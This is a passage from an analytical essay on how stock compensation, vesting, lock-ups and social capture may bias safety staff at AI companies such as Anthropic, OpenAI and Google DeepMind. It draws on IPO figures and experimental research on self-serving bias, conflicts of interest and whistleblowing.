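# Equity, social pressure and independent judgment among safety staff at AI companies

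## What do safety staff at AI companies own, and what could weaken their independence?

The few companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the dangers of their own models. These staff include people who advise on release. Some try to get a new model to help them break into a power grid or culture a pathogen, to learn before launch whether it would. Others study whether models deceive their users, or write the rules that set which safeguards a model needs before customers can use it. A bank would call such a unit a control function, meaning a department, like risk or compliance, that checks the rest of the organisation.

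Safety staff are paid by the company they check, and much of that pay comes as stock. This gives them a conflict of interest, meaning that their own interests could influence judgments they are supposed to make on other grounds. A person can have a conflict of interest without feeling it, and can still judge well. Only evidence can show how much the conflict affects judgment in practice, and whether the friendships and careers that grow up around the job add to the effect.

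### When an objection costs money

Most of what safety staff do costs the company little beyond their salaries. If a tester finds a flaw that an engineer can fix within a few days, everyone is pleased. Objections that would be expensive to act on come up at only a few points.

Release is the obvious one, because a model earns nothing until customers can use it. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). It took in about $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, or roughly $5.6 billion a month, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the registration document the company had to file before selling shares to the public. Holding back one model does not stop all of those sales, since the older models stay on the market, but customers can move to a rival within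 days.

Risk ratings get less attention but may matter as much. The large developers publish frameworks that tie safeguards to how dangerous a model proves in testing. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" in a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development. A higher rating can therefore mean new security spending, restricted access or a later launch. Test results are often ambiguous, so someone has to judge whether they justify the higher rating.

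Pausing training also costs money, because expensive computers sit idle or do less useful work. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft had delayed frontier training by more than a month and that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The company has therefore sometimes accepted such costs. Mowshowitz was more critical of the same filing. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety so that it looks like a normal company to investors.

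Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors may therefore lawfully agree to a delay that a safety researcher asks for, even at the expense of shareholders, who usually include the researcher.

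### How stock pay works

Equity is pay in the form of company shares, or rights to shares, so its value rises and falls with the company's. Two common kinds are options and restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, even if the market price has since risen. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share later, without the employee having to buy it.

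Suppose a company promises a new safety researcher 48,000 shares that vest, or become her property, over four years at a rate of 1,000 a month. With a one-year cliff, the first year's shares all vest at the end of that year, so she gets none if she leaves after eleven months and keeps 12,000 if she leaves after twelve. After two and a half years she owns 30,000 shares, and the other 18,000 depend on her staying.

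While the company is private, she has no market in which to sell her shares. It may occasionally arrange a tender offer, in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors. Say she sells 6,000 shares at $100 each and puts the $600,000 in the bank. When the company later lists on a stock exchange, staff may not sell their shares for a period called a lock-up. During that time she is worth several million dollars on paper, but the only cash she has from her shares is the $600,000 from the tender offer.

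She now concludes that the company should delay its next model. If her managers agree and the delay takes 5% off the share price, the 42,000 shares she still owns or expects lose $210,000 in value. If they overrule her and she resigns, or if they dismiss her, she forfeits the 18,000 unvested shares, worth $1.8 million, which is more than eight times as much. For someone in the middle of a vesting schedule, losing the job may be a larger threat than a fall in the share price, though public argument about equity tends to concentrate on the share price. Her $600,000 in the bank, however, makes a resignation easier to afford.

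### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares closed the first day at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). The same day, Fox Business and other outlets put the combined equity of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*).

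The final prospectus lists 1,774,342,693 shares under outstanding options and 1,026,660,010 under restricted stock units. EconoTimes calculated that at $83 a share these come to about $232.5 billion, a mean of about $43.9 million across 5,300 employees.

That mean is only a rough guide. It doesn't subtract tax or the roughly $5.2 billion that option holders would have to pay to exercise their options, at an average price of $2.91 a share. It is also inflated because the pool can include options held by former staff, while the 5,300 are all current employees. However, the pool leaves out shares that staff already own outright. The lock-up rules give some indication of how many there are. They let non-founder directors and officers, current and former employees, and consultants sell up to 10% of their combined holdings on the first day, which came to about 315 million shares. The whole group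 would then hold about 3.15 billion shares, some 350 million more than the pool behind the headline. That group excludes the seven founders, whose stakes Cameron puts at over $20 billion each.

More than half of the pool had probably not vested at the listing. None of the restricted stock units, worth $85 billion at $83 a share, had met their service condition by 19 November, according to EconoTimes. Option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which $73 billion had vested, according to *Anthropic float a windfall for staff with stock options* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Queenslander. If the same proportion of option gains had vested at the listing, about $140 billion of the pool's $227 billion value after exercise costs still depended on people staying. Recent hiring also suggests that much of the pool had not vested. Anthropic had about 940 employees at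 the end of 2024, so more than four in five of the present staff have been there for less than two years. On the four-year schedule common in the industry, most of them would still have over half of their first grant left to vest.

Anthropic disclosed only totals, not how the wealth is distributed among employees. Reuters warned that outside estimates vary widely. The most quoted come from Hill, a marketplace for private company shares, which uses a model and has no access to the payroll. Hill estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire, that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and that 598 non-founders hold at least $100 million. If those numbers are about right and refer to roughly the same 5,300 people, the median employee has about $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean, and the top 598 together hold at least about $60 billion.

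The value of an employee's stake depends more on when they joined than on their rank. Options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year had an average exercise price of 52 cents. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told Reuters that an early employee in a very junior role should do better than a senior one who arrived just before the listing. The early employees came mostly from the community of people worried about AI risk, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), so people who joined because they feared the technology are probably well represented among those with the largest fortunes. Nobody has published holdings by team, so people outside Anthropic don't know what a typical safety researcher there owns.

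#### The lock-up

Non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell up to another 35% after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, according to Reuters. For someone with exactly the mean holding, at the offer price, that makes at most $4.4 million at once and $15.4 million more in the new year, with $24 million to follow. (Only vested shares can go to market, so many people will fall short of these ceilings.)

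Some shares are released sooner, at 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gave the dates and quantities as up to 303 million shares each on 15 December and 5 January, then 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February. These shares seem to belong mainly to outside investors, since Reuters describes no releases for staff between the first day and the annual results. A further 1.7 billion shares are released on the second full trading day after those results, and the rest follow in steps over the next year. The Associated Press likewise reported, in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

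The timing is awkward for safety staff because anyone at Anthropic who advises on a release this winter will have at least nine-tenths of their stock unsold, with their largest chance to sell coming a few weeks or months later. Investors are also watching for those sales. Moadel (2026) argues in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* that insider selling and the end of the lock-ups could decide whether the price holds.

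#### The price since listing

Anthropic's share price has moved a great deal in two weeks. The shares first closed at $97.17, fell to $88.30 the next day, and touched $73.85, well under the offer price, in the week of 23 November. On 30 November they rose 15.9% and closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On the morning of 4 December they reached a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within minutes, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体). At those prices, the same pool of options and stock units would be worth the following amounts before exercise costs and tax.

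| Moment | Share price | Staff pool | Mean per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $232 billion | $43.9 million |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $272 billion | $51.4 million |
| Low, week of 23 November | $73.85 | $207 billion | $39.0 million |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $298 billion | $56.3 million |
| High, 4 December | $124.17 | $348 billion | $65.6 million |

On 30 November alone, the mean holding gained about $7.7 million. Someone who thinks the worry about equity is overblown could argue that when a holding moves by millions in a day for reasons unrelated to safety, the effect of one researcher's objection on the price is too small to detect, and a sensible person would stop trying to guess it. That seems right for an objection to a risk rating on one test, but less convincing for a decision to withhold a flagship model, which investors would notice.

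Cameron reports a value of $1.27 trillion for the whole company at the first close, while Nolan reports $1.76 trillion. The smaller figure most likely counts only existing shares, and the larger one also includes shares that options, stock units and convertible notes will create. By the larger count, the staff pool is about 15% of the company.

#### Votes and gifts

Employees other than the founders also receive Class E stock, which carries votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the staff have a formal say that few workforces have, but the people with the most money at stake can also jointly outvote a body that was designed to have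 no financial interest in the company.

Many Anthropic employees intend to give away much of their stock, and the company encourages this by adding its own shares to those they donate to charity. Its job advertisements in 2023 offered three shares for every one donated, on up to half of an employee's grant; later ones offered one for one, on up to a quarter. The company makes the match in Class N shares, according to the Associated Press report. These have no votes but are economically identical to the shares that trade on the exchange, so the charity and the donor both gain when the share price rises and lose when it falls. The seven founders have also said they will give away 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the offer price.

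### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is still private, though Reuters reported that it may list as early as 2027. Its staff therefore depend on tender offers to turn stock into cash. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. The company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, and the shortfall suggests that many holders expected the price to keep rising.

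The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was abolishing its vesting cliff, which it had already cut from twelve months to six earlier that year. According to the newspaper's sources, the change was meant to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first shares vested. OpenAI presumably had ordinary business risks in mind, and competition for recruits probably also played a part. But the same reasoning applies to a safety researcher who, in her fourth month, finds a problem her managers would rather not hear about. Under a cliff, objecting is riskiest in the first months, when dismissal would leave her with no shares. Removing the cliff ends that threat, but a larger one remains because the rest of the grant still vests only for employees who stay.

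Google DeepMind's staff receive stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Unlike safety staff at other AI companies, they can sell vested shares on the open market without waiting for a tender offer or the end of a lock-up, subject to the usual rules on insider trading. Alphabet also earns money from search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing, so the success or failure of any one AI model affects the value of their shares much less than it does for their counterparts. A DeepMind researcher who delays a release by a month therefore loses almost nothing as a shareholder.

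She would still lose her unvested stock if she left. The value of her portfolio also depends on how AI does in general. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, and Dina reported that Alphabet's shares rose 4.1% before the market opened on the day of Anthropic's listing. Alphabet stock gains when the whole industry does well, including its competitor Anthropic. A holder might feel very little pressure over a decision about one model, but more over a proposal to slow down the whole industry.

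### Four channels and three failures

Money is the easiest influence to measure, which may be why it gets the most attention. It can make someone keep quiet for fear of losing unvested shares. It can also lead to self-serving bias, the tendency to judge evidence in one's own favour without noticing. Someone with this bias feels no conflict and would sincerely deny having one.

Social ties can also weaken independence, even among safety staff who own no stock. Safety staff eat lunch with the people whose model they are testing, share their jargon and deadlines, and often like them. Over time they may come to see questions as the company sees them. Scholars of financial regulation call this cognitive capture (or cultural capture), meaning that overseers adopt the outlook of the organisation they oversee without being bribed or threatened. Staff can find it hard to distinguish this from learning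 how things really work, and some of the change in their outlook does come from such learning.

Selection can shift the overall views of safety staff without changing any individual's mind. A person who thinks nobody should build frontier models will rarely apply to a company that does, and may not get through the interviews. Among those who do join, the most alarmed may leave first. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a failing organisation (exit) and objecting from within (voice). Someone who leaves can no longer object from within. Jacob Coxon, for example, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns, spent the day of the listing outside the company's San Francisco headquarters with the protesters.

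Contracts are the most direct constraint on safety staff, though they restrict what staff can tell others rather than what they believe. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, sometimes including the existence of the agreement. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with true or public information.

These influences can lead to three different failures. Imagine a test in which a new model gives real help with a dangerous task in three trials out of twenty. In one company, the analyst wrongly but sincerely decides that the three are due to chance and rates the model safe. In a second, the analyst sees that the result is serious but doesn't press the point, because she is thinking about the launch date, her colleagues and her shares. In a third, the person who would have pressed the point has left, or took an academic job years ago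 and never applied. The analyst who has the job instead was chosen, or chose the work herself, partly because she is comfortable with such results.

The three companies look the same to outsiders, because each released its model and no safety employee objected. This makes the subject hard to study, since the absence of complaints is consistent with all three failures and also with there being nothing to complain about.

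These problems also call for different remedies. A protected reporting line helps an analyst who is afraid to speak up, but not one whose stake in the company has biased their judgment, because that analyst sees nothing to report. An outside reviewer with no stake might catch the mistake. Paying safety staff in cash rather than equity could reduce both the bias and the fear, but it would not bring back people who have already left or change the outlook that staff have absorbed from colleagues over several years.

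Some people inside the companies think owning stock makes safety staff more careful, because a disaster caused by a model would make the share price collapse. Anthropic makes a version of this argument. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. Wealth can also make staff more independent, because an employee who has saved several million dollars can resign without worrying about rent, which few bank auditors could do.

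Both points have merit, but the way the stock works limits them. A share price reflects harm to the company. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the loss falls on people who own no shares, and the price can't fall below zero however many people are harmed. Harm that would surface only after several years also matters little to a holder who plans to sell in the spring. Stock gives staff freedom only once they have sold it. At Anthropic in December 2026, they can have sold at most a tenth of what they held at the listing, plus whatever they sold in earlier private rounds. Most of the rest is still unvested, locked up or both.

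## Does a financial stake change what people believe and report?

A researcher whose shares are mostly locked up or unvested can still work out roughly what an objection might cost her. Neither a fall in the share price nor the loss of her unvested equity is certain, so she multiplies each one by its probability:

expected cost of objecting = p·d·V + q·U

Here p is the chance that her objection decides the matter, d is the fraction by which a delay would lower the share price, and V is the value of her whole holding. q is the chance that objecting gets her dismissed, and U is the value of her unvested equity.

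Suppose she holds $10 million of equity, of which $4 million has not vested. She thinks her objection has a one in ten chance of deciding the matter and that a delay would lower the share price by 5%. Her expected loss from the lower share price is 0.1 × 5% × $10 million, or $50,000. If she puts the chance of dismissal, q, at 2%, her expected loss from dismissal is 2% × $4 million, or $80,000. With these holdings, the expected loss from dismissal is larger whenever q is above 1.25%, so fear of dismissal can outweigh concern about the share price even when dismissal is very unlikely.

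| Situation | Share price (p·d·V) | Dismissal (q·U) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher above | $50,000 | $80,000 | $130,000 |
| Her advice carries more weight (p = 0.5) | $250,000 | $80,000 | $330,000 |
| All her equity has vested | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| The delay moves the price by only 0.1% | $1,000 | $80,000 | $81,000 |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody publishes p or q and the researcher has to guess them too. But the table suggests that the share price matters most to senior people, whose advice often settles the question. The bottom row is close to the position of someone at Google DeepMind.

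A cost of $130,000 is large by most people's standards, but it is only 1.3% of her $10 million holding, far less than Anthropic's shares can gain or lose in a day. Plenty of people would pay 1.3% of their wealth to stop something they thought dangerous. The $130,000 excludes her salary, her reputation and her colleagues' goodwill, which she may value more than the stock.

It also assumes that she has already decided the model's release should be delayed and is only choosing whether to say so. A stake in the company could affect her earlier, while she is still reading the test results. Most of the experimental evidence concerns that stage.

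### Why shareholders have some reason to be careful

Equity can also give staff a reason to object, because a disaster would hurt shareholders. Suppose that releasing the model now has a probability r of causing a disaster that a delay would prevent, and that the disaster would make the shares worthless. The expected cost of objecting becomes p·(d − r)·V + q·U. If r is 1%, the share-price part of the researcher's cost falls from $50,000 to $40,000. As a shareholder, she gains from a delay only if r is greater than d, which is 5% here.

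Most people would want to stop a release at a risk well below 5%. The shareholder's threshold is so high because she can lose no more than the value of her shares.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole company. At Anthropic's first-close value of $1.27 trillion, a 5% fall would cost its shareholders $63.5 billion, while a 1% chance of losing everything costs them $12.7 billion on average. Releasing the model would therefore leave them about $51 billion better off. If the disaster would also do $20 trillion of harm to other people, the expected harm is $200 billion, roughly four times what the shareholders gain. Doubling the harm to $40 trillion would not change the shareholders' calculation.

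Some options make this worse by rewarding gambling. An option to buy at today's price gains value whenever the share price rises, but its holder loses no more in a collapse than in a small dip. Anthropic's outstanding options behave much more like ordinary shares because their exercise prices are very low.

Safety staff have reasons for caution unrelated to stock. A disaster could harm them too, and many took the job because they feared one. Whether a financial stake still biases their judgment is an empirical question.

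### Reading the evidence from one side

Lawsuits are useful for studying self-serving bias because both sides read the same evidence and have good reason to avoid an expensive trial. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the case file from a dispute over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One played the injured motorcyclist, the other played the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement.

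About 28% of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. Both groups had the same facts and incentives when they bargained, and differed only in whether they knew their side while reading.

That timing suggests that the bias enters as people take in evidence, before they report a conclusion. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed their experiments and also attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information. They described a similar pattern in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, though negotiators may overstate their case on purpose. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely the same results.

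Legal training doesn't seem to stop people from favouring their own side. Stark and Milyavsky report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that lawyers and law students also tend to judge fairness in a client's favour once they represent that client.

A safety researcher knows which side she is on before she looks at the results. She knows whose model produced them, when her colleagues hope to launch it and roughly what her shares are worth.

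### Does money matter more than the role?

Each role in the lawsuit experiment came with both a viewpoint and a payoff, so the experiment cannot show which one caused the effect. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to separate the two in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

They started with 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor who was thinking of putting money into it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. (The company's auditors also leaned its way when they chose the right accounting themselves, but that difference could be due to chance.)

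The difference of eight percentage points appeared even though the auditors had no real client and nothing to gain. They also had unusual reasons to be strict. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Moore and his co-authors then recruited 112 members of the public, mostly students and other young adults, and put them in groups of four to negotiate the sale of an invented company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After giving their advice, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was really worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of accounting and finance professors had settled on.

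The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, though both groups had read the same documents. Their clients would never see these private figures, and a slanted answer could only lose the agents money.

The experimenters also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 of "future business" afterwards if their client chose to award it. The payment method made no significant difference to what the agents privately believed, and those on a flat fee slanted their valuations too.

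Pay did seem to affect agents' advice to their clients. Agents could endorse their client's opening valuation or suggest a change. The published percentages imply that about 28% of all flat-fee agents urged the client to take a more extreme position, compared with a third of those who shared in the client's gains and 56% of those hoping for future business. Each group had only about twenty agents, so these figures are rough. Still, the agents who depended on the client's continuing favour pushed hardest in the client's interest, and an employee with several years of vesting left depends on her employer in a similar way.

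In an experiment with another 112 people, every agent received a flat fee. The researchers varied whether agents never met their client, sat next to them, or spent a few minutes getting to know them. The sellers' agents again gave a higher private value, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Meeting the client made no significant difference.

The paper suggests that people paid to take a side can tell themselves they did it for the money, so they don't need to change their minds. People who take a side out of loyalty don't have that excuse, and may come to believe what they have been arguing. If that is right, equity may do more to stop staff speaking than to change what they think, and working for the company may change what they think more than equity does.

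I would not lean hard on the missing pay effect, though.

The 56 agents were split across six conditions, with about nine in each, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. A finding that $10 did not change people's beliefs is also weak evidence of how $10 million would affect them.

Forensic experts show the same bias in higher-stakes work. Courts ask psychologists and psychiatrists to score how dangerous an offender is, and experts for the prosecution tend to give higher scores than experts for the defence. The reason is unclear from court records alone, because lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, therefore paid 108 such experts to score the same case files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

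Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that Murrie was surprised by how easily the effect appeared.

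The experts showed this bias even though they were using two standard, well-researched scoring instruments. The thresholds and fixed tests in AI companies' safety frameworks may not remove bias either.

### What happened at Google when the stock rose

The closest evidence on equity itself comes from Google. Starting in 2005, the company ran internal prediction markets where employees bet play money on questions such as whether a product would be ready on time. A contract paid one unit if the event happened, so a price of 0.46 implied a 46% chance. Better forecasters were more likely to win prizes, which totaled $10,000 each quarter.

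Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analysed bets by 1,463 Google employees. On average, the employees overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by 10 percentage points. The error was much larger in markets with only two possible outcomes, where the good outcome traded at an average of 46% but came true only about a fifth of the time. New employees were especially optimistic.

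Optimism also rose with the share price. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention* links a 2% rise in Google's stock, roughly the gain on an ordinary good day, to prices 3 to 4 percentage points higher on contracts tied to the company's internal goals. The effect disappeared within a couple of days. If the rise had carried news about whether projects would succeed, the optimism should have lasted longer, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz think mood is the more likely explanation.

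They also found that the share price affected job satisfaction more among employees with larger grants of stock and options. Google did not hand out grants at random, so people with large grants may have differed in other ways. However, these employees were no more sensitive than others to the stock market as a whole, and a personality test gave no sign that they were more volatile in general. Both checks make it more plausible, but do not prove, that the stock itself was responsible.

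In the same data, employees judged job candidates and colleagues' ideas more harshly on days when the stock rose. A typical good day for the stock cut an engineering candidate's chance of passing an interview round by about 0.8 percentage points. Employees with more stock also graded ideas more harshly in general. So a rising share price doesn't simply make people lenient. Advising on a release seems closer to forecasting whether the company's own project will go well, where the optimism appeared, than to grading a stranger's interview, though this is a guess.

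Evidence from Google's internal prediction market is also somewhat reassuring. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) found that people working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet optimistically on it. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. Experienced traders bet against the optimistic bias, which had disappeared by the end of the period studied. A group can therefore be more accurate than many of its members if some members have reason to bet against the rest and everyone soon finds out who was right.

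### Does stock buy silence?

Even an employee who sees a problem clearly may not report it. Evidence on this comes mainly from accounting fraud. Fraud usually inflates the share price, so employees with options gain for as long as it stays hidden.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied whether options for ordinary employees were associated with fewer whistleblowers at companies accused of breaking financial reporting rules. They used 784 class-action cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. According to Cydney Posner's summary of the study, companies with an employee whistleblower granted staff options worth an average of 1.37% of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44% at companies without one. Employees' total option holdings were also lower at companies with a whistleblower, at 3.47% of shares compared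 with 6.14%.

The accused companies also granted the most options during the violation, on 2.49% of their shares, compared with 2.17% before it and 1.67% after it became public. Comparable companies granted options on 1.62%. Call and his co-authors think managers may have used options to discourage whistleblowing.

In a published discussion of Call, Kedia and Rajgopal's paper, Richard Sloan (2016) called its evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects, and asked for research that could rule out other explanations. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal acknowledged that they could not observe why employees spoke up or stayed silent.

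The same pattern could appear even if options had no effect on anyone. Large companies have more employees who might notice a fraud and report it, and they may also grant a smaller percentage of their shares to staff. Young, fast-growing companies may both grant more options and have weaker channels for complaints. The sample also contains only companies that somebody eventually sued, so it leaves out any fraud that employees kept secret for good.

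An experiment can avoid some of these problems. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson that is still under revision, describes an experiment with 211 people who had received stock options at work. Each read about a manager who receives about 80% of their yearly pay in options and discovers that a superior is falsifying the accounts. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

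The option holders averaged 5.69 and a control group of 216 people averaged 5.85, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper presents this as support for Sloan, but the test is weak because 57% of the control group had also held stock options at some point.

The terms of the options seemed to matter more. In some versions of the story, a quarter of the options would vest the next day, and in others the first quarter would vest in four years. The options were either valuable, with an exercise price $10 below the market price, or worthless if exercised now, with an exercise price $10 above it. People were most willing to report when the options were valuable and about to vest, with an average score of 6.04. The second-highest average was 5.80, for worthless options that were years from vesting. The reported averages imply scores of about 5.4 to 5.5 for valuable options that were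 years from vesting and worthless options that were about to vest.

Many Anthropic employees hold equity of that last kind, which is worth a lot and won't vest for some time. But the gap is only about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and the tests were one-tailed, which makes it easier to call a result significant. The hotline was also anonymous, which reduces the chance of dismissal (q in the cost formula), whereas a safety researcher who objects to a release usually does so under her own name, to people who control her career.

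The participants became willing to report partly out of self-interest. Of those with options about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud, and most recognised this as insider trading. Scheetz and her co-authors also describe a 2018 experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman, in which managers with unrestricted stock were less willing to blow the whistle than managers with restricted stock. Managers who can sell before the bad news arrives have less reason to limit the damage early.

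This gives some support to the argument that equity makes staff careful. It also complicates the idea that being able to sell makes employees independent, because employees who can sell at any time may be tempted to say nothing until they have sold. The argument from restricted stock works best for problems that will surface anyway, as a large fraud often does. But an unsafe model may do no visible harm for years, and may never do harm that investors can trace to the company.

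### Can people tell whether equity affects them?

Some Anthropic staff disagree that equity is the main problem. In a public online discussion in late 2025, a reader asked a new recruit, who was joining to help design Claude's character, why he was comfortable accepting equity. Another Anthropic employee, who held equity, said they had argued internally for measures that would cost the company money and could not remember ever thinking about the value of their shares while doing so.

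The employee did not claim to be unbiased, but thought equity had a tiny effect compared with other pressures: a social circle within the company, a secure and prestigious job, the wish not to hurt people or say something wrong, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge.

A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions, so never having thought about the money is poor evidence that it had no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably find this plausible and admitted being unable to convince them otherwise in writing, but remained confident that the money had no effect.

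The experiments give each of them some support. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that working for one side shifted private beliefs while the form of payment had no detectable effect, which fits the employee's ranking. But their participants were poor judges of their own bias. In the study that varied pay, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two sides' valuations. The agents knew they were biased and had a cash incentive to correct for it, but they still corrected far too little.

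The agents' confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In the study with flat fees, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right.

The forensic experts did no better. Even after Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their scores, the experts still tended to think that people in a different kind of job from their own were the most vulnerable to the bias, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this kind of process "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals who often don't realise how much they have been compromised.

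So the employee's account of what it feels like to object is probably accurate, but it doesn't establish what caused the judgment behind the objection. It also leaves out any objections that never occurred to the employee. The reader is right that people can miss their own biases, but this doesn't show that the employee has one, and a reader who treats every denial as further proof is no longer considering the evidence.

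Another participant in the discussion pointed out that holding equity may help a researcher persuade colleagues to accept a delay, because she can say that it will cost her money too. Outside the company, her equity is more likely to raise suspicion, since listeners can't easily tell which of her statements serve the company's interests.

### How far this carries over to safety staff

None of these experiments involved safety staff at AI companies. They most resemble safety work when the evidence is ambiguous. The auditors' cases had no clear answer, and neither does a test in which a model gives dangerous help in three trials out of twenty. If the auditors' eight-point gap applied to risk ratings, a company's own staff would approve about eight out of a hundred borderline results that someone working for an outsider would not. Most of those eight might be harmless. But a company makes few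 decisions that could determine whether a catastrophe happens, so even a modest bias deserves attention.

The agents in the valuation study had to serve a buyer or a seller, while a safety tester's job is to find what is wrong with the model. A tester who discovers a serious flaw gains standing with her team, so loyalty to her side may make her more alarmed. Someone who writes the public case for releasing the model is more like the seller's agent. People who do both jobs, or who turn the testers' findings into advice on release, are probably the most exposed to bias. They also tend to be senior enough for the share-price term in the cost formula to matter.

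Safety staff also get less feedback than Google's traders, who learned every quarter whether they had been right. If a rater wrongly decides that a model is safe, usually nothing terrible happens, and she may take that as evidence of good judgment. Experience may therefore do much less to correct optimistic forecasts of rare disasters than it did to correct the optimism at Google.

The largest unknown is how the size of a stake affects bias. A $10 million stake may bias people far more than the few dollars offered in laboratory experiments, or it may be so obvious that they guard against it. An AI company could test this by giving its safety staff the same set of ambiguous test results, labelled at random as coming from its own model or a competitor's, and comparing the ratings. It could also compare people who joined shortly before and shortly after a jump in the company's valuation. They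 would have similar jobs and outlooks but equity worth very different amounts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not make this kind of comparison at Google.

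## How can colleagues and daily work change an insider's outlook?

The agents in the valuation experiments took their client's side after reading one set of documents. A safety researcher spends years among people who want to release the next model, and she learns much of what she knows about that model from them. The Anthropic employee who thought social pressure mattered more than equity was describing this slower influence. The best-documented examples come from banking, where economists and lawyers have argued since the 2008 crisis about why regulators came to think like the bankers they oversaw.

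### Cognitive and cultural capture

In August 2008 the economist Willem Buiter told a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that the Fed had become too close to Wall Street. One of his examples was an emergency interest rate cut of three-quarters of a percentage point that January. The only news he could find to explain it was that share prices had fallen and the financial industry feared a bigger fall. Buiter thought Fed officials had absorbed the bankers' fears and view of the world, which he called cognitive regulatory capture. In an interview for the Atlanta Fed's *2013 Financial Markets Conference* (2013), he added that captured regulators lose some or all of their capacity for independent judgment.

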